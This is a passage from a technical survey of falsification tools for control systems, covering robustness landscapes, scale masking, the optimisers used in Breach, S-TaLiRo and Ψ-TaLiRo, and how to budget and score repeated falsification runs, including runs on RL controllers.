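The robustness landscape is robustness as a function of the parameters the optimiser can change. A convex function is comparatively easy to minimise because every local minimum is also a global one. Robustness is generally not convex, which Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues attribute to the nested minima and maxima in its definition and to the complexity of the simulated system.

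A small invented example shows the effect of the minima and maxima alone. Take a search with one parameter, x, between 0 and 10, and a requirement with three parts joined by "and". The first part always has robustness 3. The others have robustness |x − 2| + 1 and 2|x − 8| − 1, so the whole requirement has

ρ(x) = min(3, |x − 2| + 1, 2|x − 8| − 1).

Each absolute value is a maximum, since |x − 2| is the larger of x − 2 and 2 − x. So the formula contains only straight lines, minima and maxima.

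| x | 0 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ρ(x) | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 3 |

The function has two basins. One has its lowest point at x = 2, where the requirement still holds with robustness 1. The other contains the violations, which lie between 7.5 and 8.5. The function is flat from 4 to 6, so a small step in either direction there doesn't change its value. The slope changes abruptly at 2, 4, 6 and 8, which can mislead an optimiser designed for smooth functions.

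A purely local search that starts below 4 moves down to x = 2 and stays there, however large its budget. If it starts on the plateau, it has no direction to follow. It finds a violation only if it starts above 6, so with a random starting point it succeeds 40% of the time. Random sampling has a 10% chance of hitting a violation in each simulation, so it succeeds in about 65% of runs with a budget of 10 simulations and almost always with a budget of 50. This is why falsification tools combine local search with restarts or random exploration, and why random search is a necessary baseline.

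Inputs that can't affect the system until after a requirement's time window have no effect on robustness. The transmission's speed requirement covers only the first 20 seconds, but its seven throttle points are spread over 50. With pchip interpolation, the last two throttle points have no influence before 20 seconds. With linear interpolation, the last three throttle points and the last brake point have none, which leaves only six useful dimensions out of ten. An optimiser that searches all ten will waste simulations varying the other four. The experimenter can avoid this by ending the simulation at 20 seconds and placing all the control points before then, but has to do so for every tool.

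*Stochastic Local Search for Falsification of Hybrid Systems* (Deshmukh, Jin and colleagues, 2015) lists features of industrial control models that make optimisation difficult, including operating modes that depend on logical conditions on the inputs, switching that depends strongly on the shape of the input signal, and plants whose behaviour is highly nonlinear or occasionally discontinuous. In a car, slightly less throttle may delay or prevent a gear change, and robustness can then jump. Part-X, one of the optimisers in Ψ-TaLiRo, deals with such jumps by dividing the search space into regions and modelling each one separately. These difficulties come from the plant, so they remain when an RL controller replaces a conventional one.

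RL controllers may make the search harder still because they often saturate, issuing commands at the limits of the allowed range. *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues, 2021) examined this behaviour on simulated control tasks. Controllers that could choose any command in the range repeatedly chose extreme ones, particularly on a finger-spinning task and two walking or running tasks. The researchers also used PPO, SAC and two other algorithms to train controllers that could choose only the minimum or maximum command, and these generally performed about as well as the ordinary ones.

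Optimal control theory offers an explanation for why an RL controller may choose extreme commands. If the reward does not penalise commands, and they affect the plant's rate of change linearly, the quantity to maximise at each moment is also linear in the command. A linear function over a range has its maximum at an end, so the best command is an extreme one, except where the slope is zero. A penalty on the square of the command generally removes this effect. Changing the reward can therefore change how abruptly the controller behaves, even with the same plant and training algorithm.

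Such a controller could produce both plateaus and jumps. Suppose its command is 20 times the error, limited to between −1 and 1. For any error above 0.05, the command stays at 1, so small changes in the error don't affect it. As the error goes from −0.05 to 0.05, the command goes from −1 to 1.

The effect on robustness may be milder, because the plant smooths the commands over time. If a car switches from accelerating at 2 metres per second squared to braking at the same rate, delaying the switch by a tenth of a second changes its later speed by only 0.4 metres per second. A large jump in robustness is more likely when the switch determines whether an event such as a collision or gear change happens.

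Seyde and colleagues found that RL controllers often saturate, but they measured commands rather than robustness, so the claim that saturation makes falsification harder is still an inference. An experimenter could test it by drawing 50 random inputs with ten parameters each, changing each parameter slightly in turn, and recording how much robustness changes. This takes 550 simulations per controller. Running the same inputs on an RL controller and a conventional one with the same plant would show whether the RL controller produces more flat regions and jumps.

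### The scale problem

Requirements that combine different signals also cause what researchers call the scale problem. Suppose a car's speed must stay below 120 and its engine speed below 4,750 revolutions per minute (rpm). At a speed of 110 and an engine speed of 3,000 rpm, the robustness is min(10, 1,750) = 10. If the engine speed rises to 4,700 rpm, a violation is only 50 rpm away, but the robustness is still min(10, 50) = 10. Engine speed has no effect on the robustness until it passes 4,740 rpm.

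Hiding the engine speed is harmful if the car can exceed the engine limit but not the speed limit, because the optimiser then gets almost no guidance towards the violation. If the car can exceed only the speed limit, hiding the engine speed does no harm and may even help.

An obvious remedy is to normalise the margins, for instance by dividing each by its limit. The first state then scores min(10/120, 1,750/4,750) = min(0.083, 0.368) = 0.083, so engine speed still doesn't affect the score. The second scores min(0.083, 0.011) = 0.011, and the optimiser can now detect the approaching violation. At a speed of 110, engine speed now affects the score from about 4,354 rpm instead of 4,740. Normalising doesn't change the verdict, because dividing by a positive number can't change the sign.

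But equal scales don't guarantee a better search. The paper on ForeSee, the tool built on Breach, tested a similar requirement on a conventional transmission and rescaled the speed signal by different factors. Breach did worst when the speed was multiplied by 100, which put both signals in the thousands. It did best when the speed values were made smaller than the original ones, so that the speed margin dominated the score. The best scaling depends on which part of the requirement the system can violate, which the experimenter usually doesn't know in advance.

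With "or", the score is the larger of the two values, so the signal with the larger numbers hides the other. *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini, 2019) gives the example of a car that must travel faster than 20 whenever its engine speed exceeds 4,000 rpm. At each moment, the score is the larger of 4,000 − rpm and speed − 20. At 2,000 rpm and a speed of 50, these values are 2,000 and 30, so speed has no effect on the score. Measuring engine speed in revolutions per hour would raise the first value to 120,000 without changing the car's behaviour. Many industrial requirements have this form, in which a trigger must lead to a response.

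Their solution pursues one part of the requirement at a time. It treats the choice between two parts as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler tries to find the best of several slot machines while playing them. The algorithm tries to lower the robustness of each part and increasingly favours the one where it makes more progress. It measures progress relative to earlier robustness values, so the units largely cancel out. For example, a fall from 40 to 10 kilometres per hour is still a 75% improvement when expressed in metres per hour. In their experiments, changing the units had almost no effect on this method, and it outperformed Breach on existing benchmarks. The method handles only requirements in which "always" applies to two parts joined by "and" or "or".

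ForeSee extends the idea to requirements with more parts and deeper nesting. Its score, QB-Robustness, uses a numerical value for one chosen part and only true or false for the others. If ForeSee chooses engine speed in the first example, the state with a car speed of 110 and an engine speed of 3,000 rpm scores 1,750, and the score falls steadily as the engine speeds up. If the car breaks the speed limit, the score becomes minus infinity, which indicates a violation. When "or" joins the parts, the chosen part counts only at moments when the others are false, because a violation requires every part to fail at the same moment.

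To choose which part to work on, ForeSee arranges the parts of the requirement as a tree, with a branch for each choice, and follows a path down to a single inequality. There it runs CMA-ES for ten generations and records how far the score fell. Monte Carlo tree search uses these records to return more often to promising branches while still trying the others. This exploration takes extra simulations. If every part is equally hard to violate and all of them must fail together, no branch is better than the others, and ordinary robustness may work better.

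These tests of the bandit method and ForeSee did not use RL controllers. Masking should also occur with RL controllers, because it depends on the requirement and the sizes of the signals, whatever controller produces them. The cart-pole system that Shi and colleagues tested has an RL controller and limits on an angle and two velocities. Suppose the pole is 0.5 radians from its limit and a velocity is 1 metre per second from its own. The angle determines the score if it is measured in radians, but the velocity does if the angle is measured in degrees, because the angle margin is then about 29. Two tools could therefore receive different guidance on the same controller just because their users chose different units. Synthify, Shi and colleagues' tool, avoids part of this problem by sampling one sub-requirement at a time.

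## How the optimisers search

The optimiser in a falsification tool picks the next input to simulate. Most of the examples below assume ten parameters and 300 simulations per run, which is the simulation limit in the competition described in *ARCH-COMP 2020 Category Report* (Ernst, Arcaini and colleagues, 2020). With so few simulations, an optimiser's starting routine and default settings can matter as much as its underlying algorithm.

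### Random sampling and corner sampling

Uniform random sampling draws every parameter independently from its allowed range and ignores all earlier results. If a fraction p of the inputs violate the requirement, the chance that N simulations include a violation is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Random sampling needs about 3/p simulations for a 95% chance of finding a violation, where p is the fraction of inputs that cause one, so 300 are enough if p is 1%. It can't get stuck in a local minimum, but it does badly when several parameters have to be near their limits together. If a violation needs four throttle values in the top tenth of their range, a random input has that property with probability 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000.

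Corner sampling tries only inputs that set every parameter to its lower or upper limit. A randomly chosen corner has a one in 16 (1/2⁴) chance of setting those four throttle values to their maximum. There are 2ⁿ corners for n parameters, so ten parameters give 1,024 corners and twenty give more than a million. The method fails when a violation requires an intermediate value. In the earlier one-parameter example, where violations lie between 7.5 and 8.5 on a range from 0 to 10, both corners have robustness 3.

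In *Testing Cyber-Physical Systems Using a Line-Search Falsification Method* (2022), Ramezani, Claessen and colleagues at Chalmers University of Technology combine the two methods into what they call hybrid corner-random search. It alternates between simulating a corner and a random point, and continues with random points alone if the corners run out. It needs at most about twice as many simulations as whichever of the two methods would have succeeded sooner. They proposed it as a baseline for more sophisticated optimisers.

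### Breach's Global Nelder–Mead

Breach's default optimiser also begins with corners. In the configuration that Ernst and colleagues describe, which Breach's developers adapted for the competition, a run has three phases:

1. Simulate up to 64 corners.
2. Simulate points from a Halton sequence, which covers the space more evenly than random points do, to bring the total to 100.
3. Rank all the results and start a Nelder–Mead search from the most promising ones.

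On a range from 0 to 10, the simplest Halton sequence runs 5, 2.5, 7.5, 1.25, 6.25 and so on, with each new point filling a gap left by the earlier ones. In the one-parameter example, the eleventh point, 8.125, produces a violation. Breach starts the sequence at a different place for each random seed.

Nelder–Mead maintains a simplex, a set of n + 1 points in n dimensions, which is a triangle when there are two parameters. Each iteration tries to replace the worst point, w. If c is the average of the other points, the usual moves are:

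- **Reflection:** try c + (c − w), on the opposite side of c from the worst point.
- **Expansion:** if the reflected point is the best so far, try going further, to c + 2(c − w).
- **Contraction:** if the reflected point is poor, try a point halfway between c and either w or the reflected point.
- **Shrinking:** if contraction fails too, move every point halfway towards the best one.

If a triangle has corners (20, 20), (40, 20) and (20, 40) with robustness values 9, 6 and 7, the worst point is (20, 20). The average of the other two corners is (30, 30), so the worst point's reflection is (40, 40). If the robustness there is 4, lower than at any corner, the search also tries (50, 50).

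With ten parameters, building the first simplex takes ten simulations in addition to the one for the starting point. Each iteration then takes one or two, or more if the simplex shrinks. After the first 100 simulations and the ten for the simplex, a 300-simulation run has 190 left for iterations. On a plateau, all points have the same value, so the simplex shrinks with no information about which direction is better. The simplex can also settle in a basin that contains no violation, so the choice of starting points matters a great deal.

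If Breach consistently succeeds within 100 simulations, it has not used Nelder–Mead, the last of its three phases. Ernst and colleagues consider such problems probably trivial, because extreme inputs or a quick random exploration can solve them.

### CMA-ES

CMA-ES, which both Breach and ForeSee can use, samples inputs from a normal distribution and reshapes the distribution after each batch, or generation. The distribution has a mean m, a step size σ that sets its overall width, and a covariance matrix C that sets its shape. Each candidate is

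x = m + σy, where y is a random draw from N(0, C).

CMA-ES usually defaults to 4 + ⌊3 ln n⌋ candidates per generation, where n is the number of parameters. With ten parameters this is 4 + 6 = 10, so 300 simulations allow 30 generations. After each generation, CMA-ES ranks the candidates by robustness, keeps the best half and updates the distribution's mean, step size and covariance matrix.

**The mean** moves towards the best candidates:

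m ← m + σ Σ wᵢyᵢ,

where y₁ belongs to the best candidate. The five weights wᵢ are 0.456, 0.271, 0.162, 0.085 and 0.026.

**The step size** depends on whether recent moves of the mean point the same way. CMA-ES adds them up, with older moves counting less, in a vector p:

p ← (1 − c)p + √(c(2 − c)μ) C^(−1/2) Σ wᵢyᵢ

σ ← σ exp[(c/d)(‖p‖/E − 1)].

Here μ = 1/Σwᵢ², c and d are constants, and E is the average length p would have if the moves were random, about 3.08 in ten dimensions. With the standard constants, c/d is about 0.22. If p is 20% longer than E, successive moves point in similar directions and σ grows by about 4.5%. If p is half as long as E, the moves cancel out and σ falls by about 10%.

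**The covariance matrix** stretches in the directions that have recently worked:

C ← (1 − c₁ − c₂)C + c₁qqᵀ + c₂ Σ wᵢyᵢyᵢᵀ,

where q is another running sum of the mean's moves, without the rescaling by C^(−1/2). This lets the search learn, for example, that raising one throttle value helps only if the next one rises too.

CMA-ES learns its covariance matrix C slowly. In ten dimensions C has 55 separate entries, and the combined learning rate c₁ + c₂ is only about 0.04 with standard settings. After 30 generations, roughly a third of C's weight still comes from the initial guess. In a 300-simulation run, CMA-ES therefore gains mainly from moving its mean and adjusting its step size, and much less from adapting C.

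The first generation of CMA-ES is ten random points around the starting mean. If the mean is in the middle of every range and σ is 0.3 of the range's width, about 63% of these points have at least one parameter outside its limits. An implementation might move such values to the nearest limit, redraw them or add a penalty. Moving them to the limit places many parameters exactly at their extremes, so CMA-ES then also does some corner sampling. Papers that only name the algorithm don't specify which method was used.

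Like Nelder–Mead, CMA-ES uses only the order of the robustness values, so it cannot rank candidates on a plateau, where the values are equal. It samples from a single distribution, and once that distribution has narrowed around a local minimum where the system is still safe, only a restart will help.

### Simulated annealing

Simulated annealing follows a single point through the search space and sometimes accepts a worse one. Nghiem, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, in *Monte-Carlo techniques for falsification of temporal properties of non-linear hybrid systems*, introduced a search of this type, a random walk over inputs guided by robustness, and S-TaLiRo's annealing grew out of that work. The classic algorithm is:

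1. Simulate a random input.
2. Propose a new input, for instance by picking a random direction from the current one and a random distance along it.
3. If its robustness is lower, move there.
4. If its robustness is higher by Δ, move there anyway with probability exp(−Δ/T).
5. Lower the temperature T and repeat from step 2.

If the new input is worse by Δ = 2, the walk accepts it with probability exp(−0.5) = 61% at T = 4, exp(−2) = 14% at T = 1 and exp(−8) = 0.03% at T = 0.25. Accepting worse inputs lets the walk leave a safe basin. In the one-parameter example, a walk taking small steps from x = 2 has to climb from robustness 1 to 3 to reach the other basin. It has a reasonable chance at T = 4 and almost none at T = 0.25.

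The formula also makes annealing sensitive to the units of robustness. Suppose a move worsens a speed margin by 2 kilometres per hour, which is 2,000 metres per hour. At T = 1, the walk accepts the move 14% of the time if robustness is in kilometres per hour and practically never if it is in metres per hour, so changing the unit turns annealing into plain descent. If T is far too high, the walk accepts every move and ignores robustness. Some implementations reduce the problem by adjusting T during the run to keep the share of accepted moves roughly constant.

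Simulated annealing runs its first simulation on one random input and usually chooses the next inputs near it. It has no initial survey like Breach's 100 samples, so the result of a short run depends heavily on that first input.

### Dual annealing

Dual annealing changes both the jumps and the acceptance rule, and adds a local search. The version that matters here is the one in the Python library SciPy. According to SciPy's documentation, it draws a jump Δx in D dimensions from a distribution proportional to

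T^(−D/(3−v)) / [1 + (v − 1)(Δx)² / T^(2/(3−v))]^(1/(v−1) + (D−1)/2),

with v = 2.62 by default. This distribution has a heavy tail. Under a normal distribution, very long jumps are vanishingly rare. Here, for one parameter and a long distance L, a jump longer than 10L is still about 58% as likely as one longer than L. When a jump leaves the allowed range, the routine wraps it around to the other side.

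The temperature starts at 5,230 and falls at step t to

T(t) = 5,230 × (2^1.62 − 1) / ((1 + t)^1.62 − 1).

The routine accepts a worse point with probability

[1 − 6Δ/T′]^(1/6),

or zero if the bracket is negative. In the code, Gubian and Xiang (2018), in *Dual Annealing implementation*, set T′ to the temperature divided by the step number. Each step uses two simulations per parameter. With ten parameters, the first ten simulations change all the parameters at once and the next ten change one parameter each.

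A 300-simulation run therefore ends in its fifteenth step. At the first step, T′ is 5,230 and the routine accepts a point that is worse by 1 or 2 more than 99.9% of the time. By the fifteenth step, the temperature is about 123 and T′ is about 8.2. The routine still accepts a point that is worse by 1 about 80% of the time, but it never accepts one that is worse by 2. The classic rule with the same T′ would accept a point that is worse by 2 78% of the time.

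These defaults suit functions that take microseconds to compute, not simulations that take seconds. With ten parameters, the default limit of 1,000 steps amounts to about 20,000 simulations. Even at the fifteenth step, typical jumps are longer than a million units, so the wrapped value of a parameter between 0 and 100 is practically uniform over that range. If robustness varies by less than about 1, as it may when the requirement limits an angle in radians, the routine also accepts nearly every move, so a short run is little better guided than random sampling. If robustness varies by tens or hundreds, the routine is more selective in later steps, and changing one parameter at a time around a good point can help.

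**The cost of the local search.** By default, SciPy follows the first step with a local search, and does so again after any later step that improves on the best result. It uses L-BFGS-B, a method that moves downhill using the gradient. A black-box simulator supplies no gradient, so the routine estimates each component by a finite difference:

∂ρ/∂xᵢ ≈ [ρ(x with xᵢ raised by h) − ρ(x)] / h.

With ten parameters, computing one gradient takes 11 simulations, one at x and one for each raised parameter. After the first step of a 300-simulation run, 279 simulations remain, enough for 25 gradients. But Gubian and Xiang's code allows up to 100 iterations of local search in ten dimensions, and 100 iterations would take at least 1,100 simulations. SciPy's limit on function calls is also soft, so a local search that has started will finish even if it exceeds the limit. A run nominally limited to 300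 simulations could therefore use more than 1,000 unless the experimenter enforces the limit separately.

Whether the local search is worth the simulations it uses depends on the robustness landscape. It can reach a violation quickly on a smooth slope, but on a plateau every difference is zero, so it stops after 11 simulations without making progress. Numerical noise is also a problem, because L-BFGS-B's default step h in SciPy is 10⁻⁸. If the simulator's solver introduces an error of only 10⁻⁶ into the robustness, the estimated slope can be wrong by 100.

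### The same name for different algorithms

According to the reference page, PSY-TaLiRo's *Optimizers*, Ψ-TaLiRo's DualAnnealing class calls SciPy's dual annealing routine but turns off the local search by setting no_local_search to True. This leaves generalised simulated annealing, with its long jumps and modified acceptance rule. The user guide, also called *Optimizers*, describes the same class under the heading "Simulated Annealing". Neither name identifies the algorithm well, because it lacks the local search that "dual" refers to and doesn't use the classic exp(−Δ/T) acceptance rule.

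This matters for Shi and colleagues' comparison of Ψ-TaLiRo with their own tool. Their paper gives the classic algorithm, with acceptance probability exp(−Δ/T) and a fresh random start after a set number of moves, as the one Ψ-TaLiRo uses. But they ran version 1.0.0b3 with a maximum of 100 iterations and the other annealing settings at their defaults. The tool's documentation for version 1.0.0 describes the annealing class as a wrapper around SciPy's routine, so the experiments probably used generalised annealing instead of the published algorithm. With ten parameters, 100 simulations would end in the fifth temperature step, when T′ is still about 126.

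Other labels are just as loose:

| Label | Where | First simulations | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing | S-TaLiRo | One random input | Random walk with the exp(−Δ/T) rule |
| Simulated annealing or dual annealing | Ψ-TaLiRo | One random input | Long jumps, SciPy's acceptance rule, no local search |
| Dual annealing | SciPy's defaults | One random input | The same, plus L-BFGS-B |
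| Global Nelder–Mead | Breach in ARCH-COMP 2020 | Up to 64 corners, then Halton points | Nelder–Mead from the best samples |
| Nelder–Mead | Ramezani and colleagues' 2022 comparison | 100 random inputs | Nelder–Mead from the best sample |

A tool's name is an even poorer guide to how it searches. In the 2020 competition, S-TaLiRo used annealing on only one problem, the steam condenser with free input signals, and combined it there with a local search based on optimal control. On all other problems it used SOAR, a model-based method. The available optimisers also change between versions. The 2021 paper *PSY-TaLiRo* lists uniform random sampling, dual annealing and basin-hopping, which alternates random jumps with local searches, whereas the current reference page lists only the first two.

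By default, the optimiser in the current Ψ-TaLiRo uses its entire simulation budget, even if the first input is a counterexample. It stops at a violation only if the user sets a minimum cost, such as zero. Reporting the number of simulations used without this setting will make the tool look much slower than it was.

### SOAR and other Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation spends more computation on choosing each input in order to run fewer simulations. It usually fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives every untested input x a predicted robustness m(x) and an uncertainty s(x). The uncertainty is small near tested inputs and larger elsewhere. A formula called an acquisition function then picks the next input. A common one is expected improvement over the lowest robustness found so far, b:

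EI(x) = (b − m)Φ(z) + sφ(z), with z = (b − m)/s,

where Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and density of the standard normal distribution.

Suppose the lowest robustness found so far is b = 1. Input A is close to tested points, with predicted robustness m = 1.2 and standard deviation s = 0.1. Input B is in an unexplored region, with m = 2 and s = 1. A's expected improvement is 0.0008 and B's is 0.083, about a hundred times larger, so the optimiser simulates B even though its predicted robustness is higher.

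Expected improvement counts any reduction in robustness, including one from 1 to 0.9 that leaves the requirement satisfied. A falsification tool could instead maximise the predicted probability of a violation, Φ(−m/s). This probability is 2.3% for B and almost zero for A. *On Optimization-Based Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Ramezani, 2022) presents a version of Bayesian optimisation with an acquisition function designed to find falsifying points instead of the global minimum. The method also lets the user supply prior knowledge about where violations are likely.

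SOAR (stochastic optimisation with adaptive restarts) uses a model of the whole space to choose a starting point, then searches a small region around it with a separate local model. The region grows when the local model predicts well and shrinks when it doesn't. When progress stalls, SOAR uses the global model to choose a new starting point, favouring areas it has not yet searched. Restarting lets SOAR escape a safe basin, which a single Nelder–Mead search cannot do.

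All these methods need some data before the model is useful, so the first simulations are typically random or evenly spread. A common rule of thumb is ten simulations per parameter, which would use 100 of the 300. The model is based on the assumption that nearby inputs have similar robustness. Ramezani and colleagues warn that systems which switch between discrete modes break this assumption, making model-based search less useful unless the method handles the switching explicitly. Search is also harder with many parameters, because a few hundred points leave most of a high-dimensional space untested.

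Fitting an exact Gaussian process can also become slow, because the time grows with the cube of the number of points. A fit to 1,500 results takes about 125 times as long as a fit to 300. This hardly matters if one simulation takes a minute, but if a simulation takes a fraction of a second, fitting may add more time than it saves by reducing the number of simulations.

### Which optimisers do well on conventional controllers

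Ramezani and colleagues (2022) compared six search methods within Breach: corner sampling, uniform random sampling, hybrid corner-random search, Nelder–Mead, their own line search, and SNOBFIT, which fits simple models around the points it has tested. They ran each method 20 times per requirement, with up to 1,000 simulations per run. The test systems came from the 2019 ARCH-COMP falsification category and earlier papers. Most had conventional controllers. Two, the levitating magnet and the steam condenser, had neural controllers, but neither controller was documented as trained with RL.

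The study used additive robustness, which scores two satisfied conditions joined by "and" as 1/(1/a + 1/b), where a and b are their margins, instead of using the smaller margin. Margins of 10 and 1,750 give 9.9, and margins of 10 and 50 give 8.3, so the optimiser can detect a change in the larger margin.

Line search tries to combine extreme values, randomness and local improvement:

1. Simulate the midpoint of all the ranges.
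2. Draw a random line through the current point and extend it both ways to the limits. A parameter that reaches its limit stays there while the others continue, so the line may bend and end in a corner.
3. Simulate both ends. Then repeatedly halve the line, keeping the part around the lowest value found.
4. After three iterations without improvement, draw a new line. If the old line produced nothing better than its starting point, continue from its second-best point, which helps the search to leave a local minimum.

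Many requirements could be falsified without optimisation. Hybrid corner-random search falsified more of the examples than corner sampling, uniform random sampling or Nelder–Mead. It also needed fewer simulations than any other method on the requirements that corners or random points could falsify. It falsified one requirement for a chain of five cars in its first simulation, while all three optimisation-based methods needed more than one.

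For about a dozen combinations of requirement and input rule, neither corners nor random points found a violation. Three of these, for example, limit a car's speed only if its engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds, so a violation needs a car that goes fast while its engine runs slowly. Full throttle doesn't produce one, because it takes the engine above 3,000 and the requirement then holds automatically. With fixed-format inputs, line search falsified all three in every run, Nelder–Mead never falsified any of them, and SNOBFIT did clearly worse than line search.

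The ranking changed on other hard requirements. For another version of the transmission, Nelder–Mead did best on two requirements and SNOBFIT did best on a third. On the hardest requirement for the five cars, SNOBFIT beat line search when the input signals were free. With fixed-format signals, only line search succeeded, and in just 10% of runs. Over the whole set, line search falsified the most examples.

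That overall win should count for slightly less, because the group tried four ways of drawing the lines on these same benchmarks and reported the most successful one, whereas Nelder–Mead ran with MATLAB's default settings. Those defaults build the first simplex by changing each parameter by only 5%, so the search starts very locally. Breach's own Global Nelder–Mead, with its 64 corners, would probably have done better on the easy requirements, so the result is poor evidence against Breach's default optimiser.

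The finding about extreme inputs seems better supported, since an earlier experiment described by Ramezani and colleagues also supports it. SNOBFIT received the same positive score for every input that satisfied the requirement, so the score did not indicate how close an input was to a violation. The optimiser moved towards extreme values and did at least as well as Nelder–Mead using full robustness values.

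Guided search can still help. The cross-entropy method, like CMA-ES, repeatedly shifts its sampling distribution towards promising inputs. In *Falsification of temporal properties of hybrid systems*, it found violations faster and more consistently than S-TaLiRo's other optimisers on a set of benchmark systems. But Ramezani and colleagues cite a review of 17 gradient-free optimisers that found none to be consistently best.

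For an RL controller, corners and random points will probably find many of the easy violations, and the ranking of guided methods will probably vary between requirements. Uniform random sampling alone is too weak a baseline to test this, because Breach can beat it just by trying 64 corners, before its optimiser uses robustness to guide the search. Adding hybrid corner-random search to the comparison would show whether the guidance helped.

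## Setting the budget, repeating the runs and scoring them

Most falsification tools make random choices, so a single run is weak evidence of how well a tool performs. An experimenter has to decide how long each run may last, how many runs to make and how to turn the outcomes into a score. Published comparisons differ widely in the time limit and the number of runs.

| Comparison | Budget per run | Runs per tool and requirement |
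|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | 300 simulations | 30 |
| Shi and colleagues, first setting | 100 annealing iterations | 50, in each of 10 repetitions |
| Shi and colleagues, second setting | 10 minutes, counting every violation found | 10 |
| Ramezani and colleagues, 2022 | 1,000 simulations | 20 |
| ARCH-COMP 2021 | 300 simulations | 50 |
| ARCH-COMP 2026, general rule | 1,500 simulations | 10 |
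| ARCH-COMP 2026, Ψ-TaLiRo with ConBO-LS | 1,500 simulations shared by all of a model's requirements | 10 |
| ARCH-COMP 2026, Ψ-TaLiRo with Part-X | 2,000 simulations | 10 |
| ARCH-COMP 2026, CRLFal | 100 simulations | 10 |
| Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues | 100 simulations | 10 |

Of these, only Song and colleagues and Shi and colleagues tested controllers known to be RL controllers.

The exceptions to ARCH-COMP's simulation budget affect how its results compare. ConBO-LS, a form of Bayesian optimisation, had 1,500 simulations for all ten transmission requirements, an average of 150 each, although one simulation can count towards several requirements. CRLFal's limit of 100 simulations could only lower its falsification rate.

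With a fixed budget, longer runs also mean fewer runs. For example, 15,000 simulations allow ten runs of 1,500 or fifty runs of 300. The ten long runs can find rarer violations, while the fifty short ones measure the success rate more precisely.

### Simulations or seconds

ARCH-COMP counts simulations because its entrants use their own machines and different versions of MATLAB. Counting simulations is sensible when each one takes minutes, but it leaves out everything a tool does between them.

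Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues' LLM-Falsifier asks a large language model for each new input. On one requirement for the conventional transmission, it needed 4.7 simulations on average, compared with 251.3 for random sampling. But each iteration on the transmission took about 82 seconds, so a typical run would last over six minutes. Peltomäki and Porres (2023), in *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models*, measured roughly half a second per simulation for the same system. At that speed, random sampling would need about two minutes. LLM-Falsifier would be faster only if a simulation took more than about 1.5 seconds. Using the language model also cost about $100 for the whole evaluation.

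Training a model during the search also takes time. Peltomäki and Porres's own tool, OGAN, trains one neural network to predict robustness and another to propose inputs. On the F-16 model, which has a conventional controller, each test took 0.09 seconds to simulate and 1.2 seconds of training, so OGAN spent only 7% of its time simulating. On a conventional fuel controller, the training saved more time than it took, and OGAN's runs averaged 193 seconds against 445 for random search.

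Simulation counts don't include the work developers do before the first counted simulation. Khandait and colleagues report that ATheNA's developers reverse-engineered each ARCH-COMP model to write an extra score for each requirement, and that FlexiFal's developers set two of its parameters by trial and error.

Simulations also vary in how much computation they take. Synthify does most of its search on an imitation of the neural network that takes less computation to run. Unlike the number of simulations, the running time reflects both this saving and the time needed to build the imitation, which was about 9 of the 97 seconds that 50 runs took on average.

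Measuring in seconds also distorts comparisons, because run time depends on the processor, the number of simulations running in parallel and the programming language. A gap between a MATLAB tool and a Python tool may therefore have little to do with their search methods. Song and colleagues avoided part of this problem by running all four optimisers on the same type of server and reporting both measures. Reporting separate times for the plant, controller and search would also let readers estimate the result for a slower plant or a larger network.

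### Why the mean over successful runs misleads

The falsification rate is the fraction of runs that find a falsifying input. Papers usually report it with the mean, and sometimes the median, number of simulations over successful runs only. Because this excludes failed runs, a tool whose runs either succeed quickly or fail can look very efficient.

Two entries for the magnet controller in ARCH-COMP 2026 show how misleading the mean number of simulations can be when it covers only successful runs. The controller is a neural network, but it was not trained with RL. With free input signals, ARIsTEO succeeded in three of ten runs, after 25.0 simulations on average, while ATheNA succeeded in all ten, after 198.3. Judged by the mean alone, ARIsTEO looks about eight times as efficient, despite its lower success rate.

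An engineer who needs a counterexample would restart a failed run, and those failures cost simulations too. If a run succeeds with probability p, an average of (1 − p)/p failed runs come before the first success. With a cap of B simulations per run and a mean of s over the successful ones, the expected cost is

s + B(1 − p)/p.

For ARIsTEO this is 25 + (7/3) × 1,500 = 3,525 simulations, compared with 198 for ATheNA. Random sampling did better than either, with ten successes and a mean of 38.6 simulations. The organisers' validator did not confirm the ARIsTEO and ATheNA counterexamples for this system, so the example is more useful for understanding the scores than for judging the tools.

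The expected number of simulations with restarts depends heavily on the cap. ARIsTEO's three successful runs took a mean of 25 simulations and a median of 24, so none can have taken more than 50. Restarting after 50 would have reduced its expected number of simulations to 25 + (7/3) × 50 = 142, less than ATheNA's. But choosing the cap after seeing the results biases the estimate in ARIsTEO's favor, and three successes in ten runs are too few to estimate p reliably.

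The same problem arises with RL controllers, where the success rate and the mean number of simulations can favor different optimizers. On Song and colleagues' cruise controller trained with TD3, Breach's Global Nelder–Mead succeeded in 25 of 30 runs, and the successful runs took a mean of 107.9 simulations. Breach's CMA-ES succeeded in 16 of 30, with a mean of 30.8. If every failed run is restarted at the cap of 300 simulations, the expected total needed for a success is 168 simulations with Nelder–Mead and 293 with CMA-ES.

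But CMA-ES would probably have done better with earlier restarts. Its 16 successes used about 493 simulations in total, so at most four can have taken more than 100. Restarting at 100 would therefore have needed between about 118 and 157 simulations per counterexample. Nelder–Mead might also gain from a different cap, but calculating by how much would require the number of simulations in each run, and the paper gives averages instead.

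The mean number of simulations per successful run isn't comparable across budgets, because the average for a larger budget includes slower successes. On the version of the magnet requirement that tolerates larger position errors, OGAN succeeded in 24% of runs with a budget of 300 simulations, at a mean of 168.5. With a budget of 1,500, it succeeded in 70% of runs, but the mean rose to 607.7, which makes OGAN look much slower.

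A median over all runs avoids most of these problems. Failed runs count as longer than the budget, so the median is a specific number if more than half the runs succeed and "over 1,500" if fewer do. For the magnet, the median would be 142 for ATheNA and over 1,500 for ARIsTEO.

### How much ten or thirty runs can show

A tool that finds a violation in all ten runs may still fail in others. If its true success rate is p, the probability of ten successes is p¹⁰, which falls to 2.5% at p = 0.69, so the exact 95% confidence interval for p is 69% to 100%. If a tool finds no violation in 30 runs, solving (1 − p)³⁰ = 0.025 gives an upper limit of about 12%, so it might still succeed in one run out of nine.

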